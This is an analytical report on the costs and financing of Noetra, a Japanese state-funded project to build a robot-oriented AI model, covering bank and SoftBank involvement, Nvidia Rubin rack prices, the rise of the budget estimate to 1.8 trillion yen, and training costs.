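The banks have other reasons to be shareholders. The first model is to serve as the core of AI agents, and banks have a lot of office work that such agents could do. Most of the other investors are large companies that borrow money, issue bonds and buy other companies, so a bank that learns early about their plans for robots may be the first to offer finance. Taking part in a project that the government cares about probably also improves a bank's relations with the ministries. A small stake costs little compared with these benefits, and the bank can afford to lose it.

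Lending to SoftBank is a more ordinary business. SoftBank lists all three megabanks among its main banks, which a Japanese company regularly uses for loans and payments, so they are obvious candidates to finance its data centres. But The Daily Star's account of the 2 trillion yen does not mention any loans, and SoftBank could also use its own income or sell bonds. The megabanks could still profit from a bond sale, because SoftBank's page also lists securities firms from all three banking groups.

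A loan of 100 billion yen at 2% interest, for example, would earn a bank 2 billion yen a year. SoftBank would owe the money however well Noetra's model performed, and could repay it from its mobile phone business. The bank could also ask for the data centre as security. A shareholder in Noetra has none of this protection and would be paid last if the company failed. The banks' risk would therefore depend mainly on SoftBank rather than on the model. Adding their loans to the money behind the model would also count them twice, because SoftBank would spend them on data centres already included in the 2 trillion yen.

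Noetra itself might need a short-term loan, which the megabanks could provide. NEDO generally reimburses only costs that Noetra has already paid, so unless NEDO advances the money, Noetra will need a great deal of cash when the GPUs arrive. The banks could hardly take the GPUs as security, because equipment bought with programme money belongs to NEDO. They would have to rely on NEDO's reimbursement and could lose money if NEDO rejected Noetra's claim. For a large loan, they would probably want a guarantee from SoftBank or another core company, which would then risk much more than it paid for its shares. No such loan or guarantee has been announced.

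### Counting private investment

As of April 2026, METI had set no target for how much private investment the programme should trigger. One possible standard comes from the government's wider climate plan, which aims for 6.5 yen of private investment for every yen from the state. At that ratio, a trillion yen of state funding for Noetra's programme would have to bring in 6.5 trillion yen of private investment.

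SoftBank's data centres would make the result look much better than anything the investors have put into Noetra. If METI counted the full 2 trillion yen, it could report two private yen for every public one. Most of this would be misleading, because SoftBank committed to both sites before the programme existed. At most, the programme may have persuaded SoftBank to build more or faster.

A fairer count would start with the money paid for Noetra's shares and add wages that the state does not refund, discounts on computing and the cost of running test sites. It could also include what companies spend on robots and specialised models that they would not have built without Noetra. METI would have to get most of these figures from the companies, which would have an incentive to report high ones. Because the state pays Noetra's full costs, it cannot use the simplest measure, the share of the bill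 that a company agrees to pay itself.

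## Whether the budget covers the cost

The trillion yen that the state plans to spend on Noetra's model will probably not be enough. On 21 November 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that the expected cost over five years had risen to 1.8 trillion yen, according to Global Times' *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增，日媒：将直接加重国库负担* (2026). A more cautious estimate, based on analysts' prices for Nvidia's hardware, is about 1.15 trillion yen, more than three quarters of it for the Rubin machine and its building. Training costs much less, since a run like Kimi K2's pretraining would cost about half a billion yen on rented GPUs.

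Most of the prices are in dollars. The conversions below use 160 yen to the dollar. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* used a similar rate, about 161, in July.

### The price of a rack

Nvidia and Noetra gave no price when they announced the computer in July 2026, and The Next Web noted at the time that nobody had said what any of it would cost. Nikkei Asia's November figure covers the whole project, and no separate price for the computer was widely known by early December.

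If Noetra spent all 387.3 billion yen of the first year's budget on the 27,500 GPUs, it could pay about 14 million yen ($88,000) per GPU, or just over 1 billion yen ($6.3 million) for each of the 382 racks.

Analysts' estimates for a Rubin rack range from below that figure to well above it. Tom's Hardware reported quotes of $5 million to $7 million in July. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) relayed an estimate of $6 million to $9 million the same month. The research firm Bernstein estimated about $9.1 million in June, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026).

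| Estimate | Price per rack (million dollars) | 382 racks (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes reported by Tom's Hardware | 5–7 | 306–428 |
| Estimate relayed by MPAK | 6–9 | 367–550 |
| First-year budget divided by 382 | 6.3 | 387 |
| Bernstein | 9.1 | 556 |

At the lower prices, the first-year budget could pay for the racks but would leave little for anything else. At Bernstein's price, it would cover about 70% of them. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of the FugakuNEXT supercomputer at $740 million, so Noetra's racks alone could cost nearly five times as much.

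Bernstein's estimate is the most useful of these because it breaks down the rack's cost by part. The 72 GPUs cost $55,000 each, which Morgan Stanley also expects, and make up just under half of the total. Memory and storage add about $3.2 million, and networking, cooling and power equipment account for most of the rest.

Memory is also the main reason the estimates differ. Each Rubin GPU needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, a fast type of memory mounted next to the processor. HBM cost about $16.60 per gigabyte in June, but Bernstein expects it to cost $53 by 2027, when Nvidia will be shipping Rubin racks in large numbers. That would raise the cost of HBM in one rack from about $0.34 million to $1.1 million. At older prices, all the memory and storage in a rack would have cost about $2 million rather than $3.2 million, which explains why many press reports estimated roughly $8 million per rack.

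Noetra is exposed to this increase because its racks will probably arrive when Bernstein predicts prices will be high. Bernstein also expects Nvidia to pass memory costs on to its customers. A fixed-price contract would protect Noetra, but neither Noetra nor Nvidia has announced one.

Nvidia may be able to reduce the bill. TechNews 科技新報's *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) reported, citing the broker GF Securities, that Nvidia was cutting the memory in its Rubin racks, which could lower the related costs by almost 50%. That figure must refer to the cost of memory, since memory and storage make up only about a third of the price of a rack. Halving that third would bring the price of a rack down to about $7.5 million. Cutting the CPUs' memory would do little harm, but if Nvidia cut the GPUs' own memory, a trillion-parameter model in training would no longer fit into a single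 rack.

Waiting for the next generation of racks is unlikely to make the project cheaper. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reported that memory accounts for a large part of that rack's cost too. Rubin Ultra racks would be more powerful, so Noetra might need fewer of them, but it would have to redesign the site around different equipment.

### The building and the electricity

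Bernstein estimates that a data centre full of Rubin racks costs $47.3 billion per gigawatt, up from $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation. At the Rubin rate, Noetra's 140 MW would cost $6.6 billion, or 1.06 trillion yen, which is more than the planned budget for the entire programme.

This calculation overstates the cost because it assumes more racks than Noetra plans to buy. In Bernstein's design, each rack draws 220 kW, and the racks use 78% of the site's power. A 140 MW site could therefore power about 498 racks, while Noetra's 382 would need only about 108 MW.

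Pricing the racks and the building separately is more accurate. About $15 billion of Bernstein's $47.3 billion per gigawatt is for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment such as transformers and cooling. At 140 MW, that part would cost $2.1 billion, or 336 billion yen. Adding 556 billion yen for the racks brings the total to about 890 billion yen. If Noetra equipped the site for only 108 MW at first, it would save almost 80 billion yen.

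The cost of the building is harder to estimate than the cost of the racks, because Nvidia's racks are the same everywhere but Bernstein's figure for the site isn't specific to Japan. If the computer goes to Sakai, where 台灣產經新聞網 expects it, the former Sharp factory could provide the land and the building shell. Noetra would still have to pay for most of the power and cooling equipment, and Japanese builders can charge high prices during the current construction boom.

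Electricity costs much less than the hardware. At full load, the site's 1.2 terawatt-hours a year would cost about 25 billion yen at an assumed 20 yen per kilowatt-hour. The total for the 34 months from June 2028 to March 2031 would be roughly 70 billion yen. At 15 cents (24 yen) per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein uses as a high price, it would be 83 billion yen.

Even a 50% increase in the price of power would add only 35 billion yen to a project costing more than a trillion. The power bill matters mainly because it comes every year. After March 2031, someone will have to pay 25 billion yen a year to keep the computer running, whether or not there is a new state programme. Data-centre staff add little to the total, since Bernstein expects even the largest sites to employ only eight to ten people.

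### The estimate line by line

The other costs are small but less certain. Noetra has not said how many GPUs it rents or what it pays for them. If it rents 1,000 Blackwell GPUs for the 600 days until its own machine opens, at $4 per GPU per hour, it will pay about $58 million. The hourly price is an assumption, but a plausible one. A Blackwell Ultra rack costs about $4 million, according to MPAK. If the rack holds 72 GPUs and the owner spreads the price over four years, the hardware alone costs about $1.60 per GPU-hour, and the rent also has to cover power, a building and the owner's profit.

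If each of the planned 100 engineers costs 20 million yen a year, the team will cost about 9 billion yen by March 2031.

The cost of data could vary widely, depending on how much Noetra collects itself. If Noetra pays robot operators 5,000 yen an hour and can use 40% of the recordings, each usable hour costs 12,500 yen in wages. A million usable hours, ten times the target for Japan's largest shared collection of robot data, would then cost 12.5 billion yen in wages, or about 15 billion yen including a few hundred robots.

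| Item | Calculation | Basis | Cost (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 382 at $9.1 million | Number derived from Nvidia's GPU count, price estimated by Bernstein | 556 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 140 MW at $15 billion per gigawatt | Power published by Nvidia, price estimated by Bernstein | 336 |
| Electricity | 34 months at full load, 20 yen per kilowatt-hour | Consumption derived, price assumed | 70 |
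| Maintenance and spare parts | 3% of the racks' price a year | Assumed | 47 |
| Data | One million usable hours of robot recordings | Assumed | 15 |
| Rented GPUs | 1,000 for 600 days at $4 an hour | Assumed | 9 |
| Engineers | 100 for 55 months at 20 million yen a year | Number published, cost assumed | 9 |
| Overhead | 10% of all the above | NEDO's normal rate | 104 |
| Total | | | about 1,150 |

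The total is about 15% above the planned trillion yen. If NEDO paid no overhead, the total would still be 1.04 trillion yen. The table leaves out AIST's share of the research, any consumption tax the project cannot recover, and a reserve for mistakes.

Rented GPUs, engineers and data together account for 33 billion yen in the table, or 3% of the total. Doubling the cost of all three would not change the overall result much, whereas a 10% error in the rack price would change the total by more than the combined cost of the engineers and the data. IDC likewise expects the first year's money to go mainly into building infrastructure rather than running it.

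### Exchange rate, rack price and landlord

Parliament sets the budget in yen, but Nvidia's prices are in dollars. The first year's 387.3 billion yen buys $2.4 billion of hardware at 160 yen to the dollar, and would buy $3.2 billion at 120 yen. News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls 2.7% as AI Spending and Oil Revive Inflation Fears* reported that in July the yen was near its weakest level in 40 years and oil cost more than $100 a barrel. A weaker yen can make the computer's electricity more expensive as well as its hardware, because Japan imports most of its fuel.

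The next table gives the total for three rack prices. It keeps the building's cost fixed in yen because Japanese firms would do most of the construction. In the last column, another company pays for the building and Noetra rents it. The rent is about 39 billion yen a year, assuming the owner spreads the cost over 15 years and earns 5% a year on the investment.

| Price per rack | Total at 140 yen to the dollar (billion yen) | At 160 yen | At 180 yen | At 160 yen, with a rented building |
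|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 800 | 850 | 890 | 600 |
| $7 million | 930 | 990 | 1,060 | 750 |
| $9.1 million | 1,060 | 1,150 | 1,230 | 900 |

A 20-yen change in the exchange rate moves the total by about 85 billion yen at Bernstein's rack price. The government could remove this risk by buying dollars in advance at a fixed rate, though it would also give up any gain if the yen recovered.

The rack price matters more, because each extra million dollars per rack adds about 73 billion yen to the cost, including maintenance and overhead. At $7 million per rack and the current exchange rate, the project would use up its trillion yen almost exactly. The original budget therefore looks reasonable for the prices Tom's Hardware reported, but it leaves no margin.

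Renting the building would reduce the total by about 250 billion yen, enough to bring the project below a trillion yen even at Bernstein's price. This is the largest saving that doesn't require a smaller computer. SoftBank, which has a site at Sakai, is an obvious possible landlord. However, the programme would pay rent only until March 2031, so part of the saving is a cost left to whoever runs the computer after that.

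The project's budget will probably pay for the building, because 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the state's trillion yen is meant for both the computing centre and research on the model.

### From 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion yen

Nikkei Asia blamed the increase to 1.8 trillion yen on memory prices and the weak yen, and expected purchasing costs to keep rising. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has little reason to favor a Japanese project, but its summary attributes the figures clearly, and the direction of the change agrees with the analysts' estimates.

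The size of the increase is harder to explain. The rack price alone could account for the 1.8 trillion yen only if a rack cost about $18 million, twice Bernstein's estimate, which already allows for a tripling of HBM prices. The exchange rate alone could account for it only if a dollar cost about 315 yen.

The yen moved little between the first plan and the launch. In December 2025, The Daily Star converted the 3-trillion-yen project into $19 billion, at about 158 yen to the dollar. By July 2026 the rate was about 161, only 2% higher. The yen's depreciation therefore explains little of the increase, unless the government had planned with a much stronger yen or the currency fell sharply in the autumn.

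The original figure of one trillion was therefore probably too low from the start. It was in the news in December 2025, seven months before Noetra announced the size of its computer. Global Times also mentions the view that the first estimate was too optimistic for a plan lasting several years. The new figure of 1.8 trillion may include items that the line-by-line estimate leaves out, such as more storage, a larger research programme or a reserve for further price rises. Without a published breakdown, it isn't possible to tell how much of the new figure is already certain.

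Private investors cannot cover the difference. Nikkei Asia put the combined investment of all 44 companies at about 1 billion yen, the first public figure for what the shareholders have contributed. That averages 23 million yen each, roughly the assumed cost of one engineer for a year. If the companies had to provide the extra 800 billion yen, each would pay about 18 billion. Taxpayers will therefore bear any increase unless METI changes the plan.

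The government could probably afford an extra 800 billion yen. Under its growth strategy, it expects 10.5 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040, according to Global Times. The extra money would be about 8% of that, but it would bring Noetra's share to more than a sixth.

The timing of the payments is a more immediate problem. By the opening in June 2028, the racks and the building would have cost about 980 billion yen, including overhead. If the government spread the rest of its planned trillion evenly over four years, Noetra would have received only about 690 billion by the end of fiscal 2028, nine months after the opening. METI therefore needs a much larger budget for fiscal 2027 than the 153 billion yen an even split would provide, or has to arrange for Noetra to pay in instalments. The draft budget due in late December 2026 should show whether the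 cabinet accepts the larger amount.

### Buying fewer GPUs

METI could also keep the budget at a trillion yen and shrink the computer. By the line-by-line estimate, Noetra would have to give up 51 racks, leaving about 23,800 GPUs. If the project costs 1.8 trillion yen and the whole increase depends on the size of the machine, a trillion yen would pay for only about 15,000 GPUs.

Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Tokyo think tank, considers even the full number of GPUs far too small for a physical AI model with a trillion parameters. According to Global Times, he argues that besides pretraining, the project needs GPUs to process video, label it with language models, generate synthetic data and run simulations. Noetra would also have to reserve capacity for Japanese developers who want to adapt the model. If the budget is fixed and each GPU costs more, fewer GPUs will be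 available for all of this work.

He is right about the list of tasks, but his conclusion depends on how ambitious Noetra is. With 15,000 GPUs, the machine could train a dense trillion-parameter model in about 15 days, and a mixture-of-experts model would take far less time. The machine would fall short in training on long videos at high frame rates and in simulation, for which Noetra has published no requirements. A smaller computer would therefore limit how much the model could learn about the physical world, and how many outside groups could use the machine, before it limited the number of parameters.

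### The cost of one training run

The price of a training run depends on how the owner accounts for the hardware. Bernstein spreads the cost of a data centre over six years. If Noetra did the same for the racks, and spread the building over 15 years, each Rubin GPU would cost about $4 an hour:

- $2.40 for its share of the rack
- $0.64 for electricity
- $0.58 for the building
- $0.43 for maintenance

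This happens to match the assumed rent for a Blackwell GPU, but a Rubin GPU does several times as much work in an hour. The figure holds only if the machine is always busy. If it were busy only half the time, each productive hour would cost almost twice as much.

| Pretraining run | Computation (FLOP) | On rented Blackwell GPUs (billion yen) | On the Rubin machine (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
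| Like Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Like Kimi K3, if trained on 33 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Dense model with a trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 21 | 3.5 |

The rented GPUs calculate with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, and the Rubin machine with 8-bit numbers at 35%. Using 8-bit numbers on the rented GPUs would roughly halve their cost. Even if experiments, later training and failed runs multiplied the cost of a model like Kimi K2 by ten, it would cost about 5 billion yen on rented GPUs, or 0.5% of the planned trillion yen.

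Noetra therefore doesn't need a trillion yen to train a trillion-parameter model. Most of the budget pays for computing for other work, which is good value only if that work keeps the machine busy and the machine stays in use after the programme. If the government wrote off the whole machine by March 2031, each GPU-hour would cost more than $9, over twice as much as under the longer accounting period.

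### What the American companies spend

The four largest American buyers of data centres plan to spend far more than Noetra. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend Noetra's planned five-year budget in about three days, and the higher figure of 1.8 trillion yen in less than six.

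Much of this money goes into computers that serve customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But if only 1% of the total went into training new models, that would be $7.4 billion in one year, more than the trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) that Noetra has for five years.

The difference is also growing. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), and plan to spend up to 80% more in 2026. Noetra will have the same 27,500 GPUs in 2031 as in 2028 unless the state pays for more.

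### Cheap to match, expensive to keep up

Falling costs help Noetra with its first target, matching existing open models. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question.

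If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would drop by a factor of about 47 between December 2026 and June 2028. A task that costs 100 yen today would cost about 2 yen when the Rubin machine opens. A trend this steep may well slow down, but even a much slower decline would make today's abilities very cheap by then.

Epoch AI measured the cost of using a model, not the cost of training one. The two are related, because a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one is usually cheaper to train too, but training costs seem to fall more slowly. The methods behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 were about 2.5 times as efficient as those behind Kimi K2, released a year earlier. At that pace, the same result would take about a quarter of the computation after 18 months.

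Better hardware lowers the cost of computation only modestly. A Rubin rack performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a Blackwell rack, according to Bernstein. But it costs $9.1 million, compared with about $4 million for a Blackwell rack, so a dollar buys roughly one and a half times as much computation. Most of the savings have to come from better methods and data, which developers of open models often publish.

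In 2028, these trends should make it cheap to match today's open-weight models. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would cost about 600 million yen on the Rubin machine with today's methods, and perhaps 150 million with 2028 methods. A shortage of engineering skill would be a more likely obstacle than a shortage of money.

But the leading developers benefit from the same savings. If a training method becomes four times as efficient, Noetra can repeat an old result for a quarter of the cost, while a leader can train a better model with four times as much effective computation for the same price. The leaders are also spending more each year. To stay a fixed distance behind them, Noetra would have to increase its spending about as fast as they do, but its planned budget falls sharply after the first year.

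Even the first target could become difficult to meet, because METI revises its performance goals every year. By 2028, Japanese companies will compare Noetra's model with the free models of that year rather than those of 2026.

Recordings of physical work don't become cheaper in the same way, because someone has to operate the robot or wear the camera. At 12,500 yen per usable hour, 100 billion yen would pay operators for 8 million hours, eighty times the target for Japan's largest shared collection. Noetra could free up that money by leaving out 35 of its 382 racks, along with their share of the building, maintenance and electricity.
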